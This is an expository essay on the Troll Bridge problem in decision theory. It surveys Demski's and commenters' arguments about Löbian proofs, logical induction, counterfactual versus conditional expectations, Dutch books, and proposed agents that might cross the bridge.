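Demski conceded that in chess, expecting more dumb moves after a dumb-looking one is not a mistake, and that if the agent at the bridge is doing the same thing, its reasoning makes sense. He still maintained that the inference is bad if the *only* reason the move looks dumb is that dumb moves would follow it, but admitted that he had no natural chess position in which anyone would reason like that.

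He also moved the argument to the probabilistic agent. He could imagine concluding that the proof-based agent is like the sane chess player, because it has an outside reason to distrust a crossing. It can't know that the bridge is safe, and it never takes risks unless something has gone wrong with it. Gurkenglas's version of the proof supports this, since it relies on Gödel's theorem without first assuming that crossing is bad.

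The probabilistic agent has no such reason. It can cross as a calculated risk without proving anything about its own consistency, so Gurkenglas's proof doesn't apply to it. Only the Löbian proof connects its crossing to the chicken rule. An observer who sees this agent cross should still expect an explosion, but only because the agent has already rejected every ordinary reason to cross. If it had crossed because it judged the bridge probably safe, the observer would have expected it to reach the other side. The observer's inference depends on the agent's belief, so it can't justify that belief.

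This makes the unfairness charge fairly strong for the proof-based agent but much weaker for the probabilistic one. Demski was more inclined to say that Troll Bridge may be "too hard", and that we can't demand so much of our counterfactuals, than to call the agent's belief reasonable.

### The Smoking Lesion comparison

Troll Bridge resembles an older objection to EDT. In the Smoking Lesion problem, smoking is harmless, but a lesion makes people more likely both to smoke and to get cancer. An evidential agent that would enjoy smoking seems bound to abstain, because smoking would be evidence that it has the lesion, even though abstaining wouldn't remove the lesion. In Troll Bridge, the inconsistency of the agent's logic plays the role of the lesion. It would make the agent cross, and separately it would make the troll set off the explosives. The agent doesn't cross because crossing would be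 evidence that its logic is inconsistent, but staying off the bridge has no effect on whether it is.

Demski calls Troll Bridge "the real smoking lesion" because he is generally dissatisfied with how the original smoking lesion problem is set up. EDT's well-known reply to the original is that if the lesion works by making people want to smoke, an agent that notices its own desire already has evidence of the lesion, and smoking adds no more. This reply doesn't work for Troll Bridge, where looking more closely at its own reasoning leads the agent to the Löbian proof. Demski similarly says that his defences of EDT against arguments like the chess example work for the chess player but fail for Troll Bridge.

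The complaint comes from a defender of EDT. In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, Demski argues that EDT gives the correct counterfactuals, because an agent whose counterfactual expectations differ from its conditional ones will accept a set of bets that is certain to lose. He still calls Troll Bridge "real and concerning" there, and says EDT agents do silly things in it.

### Does uncertainty save the agent?

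If the agent's certainty causes the problem, a natural remedy is to make the agent less certain. Andrew Sauer argued that an agent that was confident of its own consistency, but not certain of it, would cross. Crossing would have positive expected utility, which is a good reason to do it.

Demski answered that even an uncertain agent becomes certain of what it proves, so if the Löbian proof works, the uncertainty that was supposed to protect the agent disappears. Sauer then identified the step that seemed to fail. In the original proof, if the agent crosses, PA must have proved that crossing yields +10 or 0, but an uncertain agent doesn't need a proof of either, because being 99% confident that the bridge will hold is enough for it to cross.

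That is a sound objection to the original proof, and Demski added the probabilistic version to his post to address it. In that version, an agent that respects logic loses its 99% hunch under the proof's first supposition. Sauer's agent can keep the hunch only if it doesn't know of the proof or doesn't fully believe it.

The commenter who suspected that a limited agent might never find the Löbian proof also saw a problem with reading □ more narrowly, as "provable by the agent's own search". The agent would then notice anything provable in this sense, but a search that can prove only finitely many things does not contain PA, so Löb's theorem doesn't apply to it.

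Demski's answer was Critch's version of Löb's theorem for limited searches. The agent's search is finite, but it is still a search for proofs in PA, and PA can prove statements about what a search of that length would find. For the bridge, let φ(k) be "if the agent with search limit k crosses, U = −10". The theorem requires that φ(k) be true whenever it has a short enough proof. This condition appears to hold for an agent that checks every proof up to its limit and fully believes what it finds. The agent should also find the resulting proof, because it is short compared with the agent's limit. A single argument covers all large k, and writing down a particular k in Critch's proof system takes only about log k characters. An agent with a small limit, or one that samples proofs instead of checking them all, could miss the proof.

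### The agent that crosses until it stops

An agent that uses logical induction is the most serious test of the uncertainty defence, because Demski expects it to disregard a long record of safe crossings. Logical induction works like a market in which programs called traders bet on mathematical sentences. The prices serve as probabilities, and traders who bet badly lose their money.

The 2019 post doesn't prove that such an agent would stop crossing, but *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (Demski, 2017) sketches a proof for a related agent. That agent runs the market for a short time, f(n), and uses those early prices to choose a policy, which then decides how to use the prices from a longer run of length n. The agent gets 5 for staying, 10 for crossing, and 0 for crossing while exploring. The argument is like the one for the exploring agent, except that a proof by time f(n) that crossing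 yields 0 makes staying the best policy only if n is large enough for the prices to be roughly consistent about such things. The conclusion from Löb's theorem therefore holds only for large enough n, and from then on the agent crosses only when it explores.

On this argument, an agent that starts out believing it can cross safely also ends up refusing. Making f grow more slowly only delays the refusal, because any f that keeps growing eventually reaches the proof. Demski wrote that he had not checked the sketch in detail, and he credited its ideas mainly to Eisenstat.

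In the comments on that post, Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, said he did not believe the argument and warned that "sufficiently large" and Löb's theorem both need to be handled very carefully. He suggested a test case in which one trader starts with 90% of the market's money and badly wants to cross. This case tests the argument's weakest step, because if that trader is still rich when the proof arrives, it might keep the price of a safe crossing high. The agent would then cross without exploring and collect 10. The supposed proof would not have made crossing bad, so Löb's theorem could not be applied.

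Demski replied that it depends on how quickly the market responds to proofs. If prices jump to 100% as soon as something is proved, the rich trader immediately loses all its money and the step holds. If prices only move there quickly, he would be surprised by a different result, but he could see how the delay might block the proof. Some variants of logical induction cross the bridge because they follow logic only loosely.

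## Can another way of reasoning cross, or can the troll always adapt?

Refusing to cross looks like a fault in the agent if another method gets across and also works well in other problems. But if every method has some troll that defeats it, losing to that troll is weak evidence against the method. A single safe crossing wouldn't settle this, because an agent whose whole program is "cross" gets +10 from the consistency troll, and nobody would recommend that agent. Weatherson (2024) argues in *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?* that for almost any two decision theories, somebody can find cases where one does better on average than the other, and he gives a case where EDT predictably does worse than CDT. It would be more telling to find an agent that crosses for a reason it could defend in other problems, and that still crosses after someone rewrites the troll to defeat it.

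All the proposed escapes are meant to make the premise of Löb's theorem fail, namely that if the agent's logic proves that crossing yields −10, then crossing does yield −10. An agent could do this by not believing the proof, never reaching it, or believing it and crossing anyway.

### A market with capped bets

Logical inductors that follow logic loosely may not believe the proof. The post *passing troll bridge* develops one such design for a bridge where the reward is 1 for crossing safely, 0 for crossing while exploring and 0.5 for staying.

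The design responds to a weakness in standard logical induction. Each trader has a budget, and the market scales down bets that could lose more than the budget allows. But the market counts only the losses that are still possible given the proofs so far. Once a sentence has been proved, buying it cannot lose money, so the budget no longer limits how much of it a trader can buy. A trader with almost no money can wait for a proof that crossing is bad and then buy an enormous number of shares. This would overwhelm even a very rich trader that favors crossing, like the one in Christiano's test case. The market's prices then reflect the proof, the agent crosses only when exploring, and the premise of Löb's theorem seems to hold.

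The remedy is to cap how many shares a trader can buy or sell in a day, even on a bet that is certain to win. The designer also adds an "enforcer", a trader with a large starting budget that bets on safe crossings. It buys shares that pay $1 if an attempted crossing succeeds, starting when their price falls below 51 cents and spending everything it has by 50.5 cents. While its money lasts, the market values crossing at more than 0.505, so the agent prefers crossing to staying, which is worth 0.5. Traders who bet against the enforcer lose money on average, because they sell it shares for at most 51 cents that nearly always pay $1. The cap prevents them from winning with one gigantic bet. A proof that the bridge will explode would therefore no longer make the market predict an explosion, and the Löbian argument fails.

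The argument depends on news of past crossings not arriving in an order biased towards explosions. It also depends on an unproved conjecture, similar to known results about gambler's ruin, that a player with losing odds and much less money than its opponent will almost certainly never catch up. The post's author was extremely confident of the conjecture, but called the solution "custom-designed and horribly hacky" and expected the true solution not to need exploration. The capped market isn't strictly a logical inductor, because a trader can exploit the delay before its prices reflect what has been proved, but the author reports that every theorem in the original paper on logical induction still holds for it.

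In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, Demski finds it worrying that this kind of escape is unprincipled, and he parodies the advice as "hang loose in this one case, would you?" Tying beliefs more closely to proofs removes ways of losing money, so the principles of good belief support doing so, and none of them justifies loosening that tie just so the agent can cross a bridge.

The cap also protects any rich trader, whatever it bets on. Suppose a trader bets heavily that wolves will attack anyone who takes a $10 bill. In the standard market, a proof that taking the bill yields $10 defeats that trader at once. With capped bets, the trader could presumably steer the agent towards a $5 bill until its money ran out. The agent at the bridge crosses because its designer gave the money to the right trader, which is uncomfortably close to writing "cross" into its program.

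### Not thinking about it

Chantiel suggested that an evidential agent could avoid reaching the proof by stopping its thinking in time. When Demski asked for a rule about when to stop, Chantiel proposed an extra action, "stop thinking about this thing", which the agent would evaluate every so often by ordinary EDT. In the comments on *Troll Bridge*, Chantiel added that the habit of avoiding such proofs might be enough to make them fail. The original argument assumes that an agent that crosses despite a proof against crossing has a dumb reason. This agent might have crossed because it avoided that train of thought, and it considers avoiding it perfectly reasonable.

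Demski answered that an ordinary evidential agent has to finish calculating its expectations before it can choose. The proposal needs an agent whose beliefs improve as it thinks longer, such as one that uses logical induction. That agent must stop thinking very early, because the Löbian proof is short, but its early beliefs are unreliable. If they wrongly mark a useful line of thought as harmful, the agent has no way of finding out.

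Chantiel also suggested a rollback, in which the agent restores the beliefs it had before it found the proof and marks that path as forbidden. If it did this with every discovery that lowered its expected utility, it would ignore all bad news, so Chantiel would let it choose its own rollback rule using EDT. Demski doubted that an agent could forget so cleanly. It would need some trace of the rollback to avoid finding the proof again, and it might work out from that trace what it had forgotten. Forgetting can also come too late. For example, a powerful being might reward one action and punish all others, but only if the agent realises that this is the scheme. An agent that realises this and then rolls back still faces the punishment, but no longer knows how to avoid it.

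That last example concerns a different problem, since the troll doesn't punish anyone for having once seen a proof. Demski's replies show that stopping and rollback are not yet a decision theory, but not that an agent using them would fail at the bridge. Chantiel also pointed out that in some other problems, agents do worse by thinking about a predictor in too much detail. An agent may therefore need some control over its thinking anyway.

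### Believing the proof and crossing anyway

Demski's own proposal changes how the agent chooses but keeps its beliefs fully logical. Eisenstat had presented Troll Bridge as an argument for CDT in Demski's broad sense. Demski resisted for a long time because he didn't see how anyone could say which logical counterfactuals are correct, but he gradually realised that Eisenstat didn't think anyone had to. Probability theory only requires people's beliefs to fit together, and leaves them to judge how likely rain is. A theory of counterfactuals could likewise set a few constraints and leave the rest to the agent. The most permissive version has one basic axiom, which is that if B is true, and A would be true if B were, then A is true. Such an agent can prove that crossing yields −10 and still value crossing at +10.

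Demski rejects the permissive version because of the losing bets mentioned earlier, known as a Dutch book. An agent values bets on an action using its conditional expectations beforehand and its counterfactual expectations while choosing. If these differ, a bookmaker can sell it a bet and buy it back for less. *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) also constructs a Dutch book against CDT that works over several choices. The loss shrinks as the action becomes less likely, as Demski noted in *Dutch-Booking CDT*, an earlier version of his argument. Such bets therefore give an agent little reason to change its beliefs about a bridge it almost never crosses.

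His solution is that counterfactual and conditional expectations should match in the situations an agent really faces, but may differ within a supposition. Take an agent that expects +10 from crossing and 0 from staying, on both kinds of expectation. The bookmaker has no difference to exploit. The Löbian proof would now have to go like this:

1. Suppose the agent's logic proves cross → U = −10. Its conditional expectation for crossing drops to −10, but its counterfactual expectation stays at +10, because nothing forces it to follow proofs.
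2. Suppose the agent crosses. It does so because its counterfactuals favour crossing by 10 to 0. It has no chicken rule, and crossing because that looks like a good idea isn't a dumb reason.
3. The troll does nothing, so U = +10.

Löb's theorem would apply only if step 3 gave −10. It doesn't, so the logic cannot show that a proof of cross → U = −10 would make that statement true. The agent finds no proof against crossing, its conditional expectation never actually drops, and the two expectations differ only within the supposition. The proof for the consistency troll also fails, because this agent doesn't need a proof before it crosses.

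Chantiel objected that an agent willing to ignore a conclusive proof might make mistakes on other problems. Demski replied that he was making exactly that sacrifice, and that something like it seems necessary because an agent whose expectations always follow proofs refuses to cross. He wants agents to learn their counterfactuals from experience. An agent that has crossed many similar bridges and collected +10 each time has good reason to expect +10 again.

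But an agent can test only the actions it takes. Demski gives the example of a repeated Newcomb's problem with $1 in the small box and $10 in the big one. An agent that reasons about physical causes might take one box as an experiment, get $10, and conclude that taking both would have paid $11. No observation directly refutes this, so the agent may go on believing it, although taking both boxes only ever pays $1. An agent whose counterfactuals are free to disregard the Löbian proof is also free to keep this mistaken one.

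Demski therefore wants extra constraints that make the two kinds of expectation converge without making counterfactuals follow proofs. He said in 2021 that he had not yet constructed a theory that does this. He was tempted to build the match into the agent's starting beliefs, but thought this might make the agent vulnerable to Troll Bridge again.

Demski has sketched one candidate, a new kind of conditional bet. An ordinary bet on +10 given crossing combines a bet that the agent crosses and gets +10 with a hedge that returns the stake if it stays. A proof of cross → U = −10 makes the first part worthless, and the price collapses. If traders could only buy the two parts together, a trader who bet on the proof would profit only if the agent crossed and got −10, which doesn't happen. Demski admitted that this "sounds like a huge hack". A later commenter described a different theory under which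 the agent crosses and seems to avoid the Dutch book, but hadn't fully formalised it.

### A troll that punishes departures from EDT

The troll can adapt by also counting a chicken rule, or a difference between the agent's counterfactual and conditional expectations, as a dumb reason to cross. If crossing provably yields −10, Demski's agent crosses because of such a difference, so the troll blows up the bridge. This restores the premise needed to apply Löb's theorem.

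Demski doesn't think this troll creates a real dilemma. It punishes everyone who decides differently from EDT, and EDT doesn't cross, so obviously nobody should cross.

A defender of EDT might say the same about the original problem, where EDT doesn't cross either. That argument fails for the consistency troll, which ignores how agents decide and lets Demski's agent get +10 as long as PA is consistent. The defender has a stronger case with the clause troll, which does look at reasons, but an agent that crosses because it judges crossing worthwhile is still safe. With the new troll, no agent can weigh its options, decide to cross and survive.

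The defender can make a stronger case with Demski's own standard, under which a reason is bad if the theory's proponents should agree that it looks bad. Demski's Dutch book argument implies that a mismatch between the two kinds of expectation is bad, so the new troll seems a legitimate opponent for his theory, and his agent can't beat it. He could answer that a mismatch within a supposition would be harmless if this troll didn't punish it, because nobody can place bets there. That defence is reasonable, but the new troll is still harder to dismiss as merely a punishment for disagreeing with EDT.

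Chantiel tried a similar rule, under which the troll punishes agents whose counterfactuals don't match reality, but this time the proof fails. Under the suppositions, the agent has *proved* that crossing yields −10 but expects +10. To conclude that its expectation is false, we must already know that crossing yields −10, which the argument was meant to establish. Chantiel conceded the mistake. The troll can defeat Demski's agent by punishing it for contradicting its own proofs, but this argument doesn't show that the troll can defeat it by punishing it only for being wrong.

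### A troll for any logic

A commenter on *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* proposed a more general troll. Suppose the agent takes its counterfactuals from some system of reasoning, X, instead of from PA. The original proof no longer works, because a contradiction in X need not be a contradiction in PA. The new troll therefore blows up the bridge if X is inconsistent. The agent crosses only if X proves that crossing would yield +10 or 0. The original proof then works inside X as it did inside PA, with every "if" read as a counterfactual, and the agent stays.

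The commenter argued that separating X from PA doesn't help, because X still determines what the agent does, and the proof works again if X can represent that fact. X can avoid the proof only if it lacks something PA has, and then one could give the agent the weaker logic from the start, without a separate system for counterfactuals.

Demski replied that the argument doesn't work if X is extremely weak, and that he had intended X to be weak because his counterfactuals are allowed to violate logic. But he agreed that an X that merely behaves like logic is a serious concern. A version of logical induction with no built-in logic doesn't seem to have a Troll Bridge problem, but it would have one if it came to assign high probability to something like PA. His own proposal could also make the agent refuse to cross if the wrong traders had the money at the start.

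Whether the agent crosses therefore depends on its starting beliefs. By Demski's first test, a problem is a real Troll Bridge only if the agent refuses to cross whatever its starting beliefs are. It is progress that refusal is no longer inevitable, but this doesn't show that refusing is irrational. Demski said he was only making the definition of a rational agent broad enough to permit crossing. He added that if he thought the Troll Bridge proof was actively irrational, he should be able to specify an X that rules it out, but "I don't have any proposal for that."

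The commenter took this as a reason to doubt the whole approach. If nobody can identify a bad inference in the proof, an agent that learns to make good inferences should learn to make the same ones. Demski suspected the step from "A and B are not both true" to "A would not be true if B were". The commenter replied that the proof in X doesn't seem to use that step, since it treats every "if" as counterfactual from the start. The commenter also imagined an agent that starts out believing that crossing yields −10, so it never crosses and never gets evidence that could correct it. A theory that lets another agent cross because it started out expecting +10 doesn't explain which agent is right.

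### Learning by crossing

Demski's later paper with Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer, *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (2023), suggests a way to choose without settling what would have happened if the agent had chosen differently. Its agents face a long series of decisions and learn only from the rewards they receive. The theory leaves the rewards of untaken options undefined.

Each hypothesis the agent considers recommends an option and predicts its reward. If a hypothesis keeps predicting a higher reward than the agent expects, the agent must keep testing it by taking the option it recommends. The agent may keep rejecting the hypothesis only if the total shortfall of actual rewards from predicted rewards in these tests grows without limit. The agent's own estimates must also not exceed its actual rewards on average in the long run.

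If PA is consistent, crossing the consistency troll's bridge always yields +10, so a hypothesis that recommends crossing and promises +10 passes every test. (The payoffs would need rescaling, since the theory uses rewards between 0 and 1.) Such an agent can't reject this hypothesis forever, so it must come to expect +10. Because it also may not overestimate its rewards in the long run, it must cross nearly every time. A hypothesis based on the Löbian proof could recommend staying and promise 0, but that would give the agent no reason to reject the higher promise.

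A troll could stop this agent by blowing up the bridge whenever the agent crosses as a test. The hypothesis would then fail every test, and the agent would be right to reject it. But this is much like punishing a reinforcement learning agent for exploring, which Demski called unfair. He thought it quite plausible that learning agents of that general kind would handle Troll Bridge well by discarding models that fail there, though "without giving us insight into the correct reasoning". They could cross without identifying a mistake in the Löbian proof.
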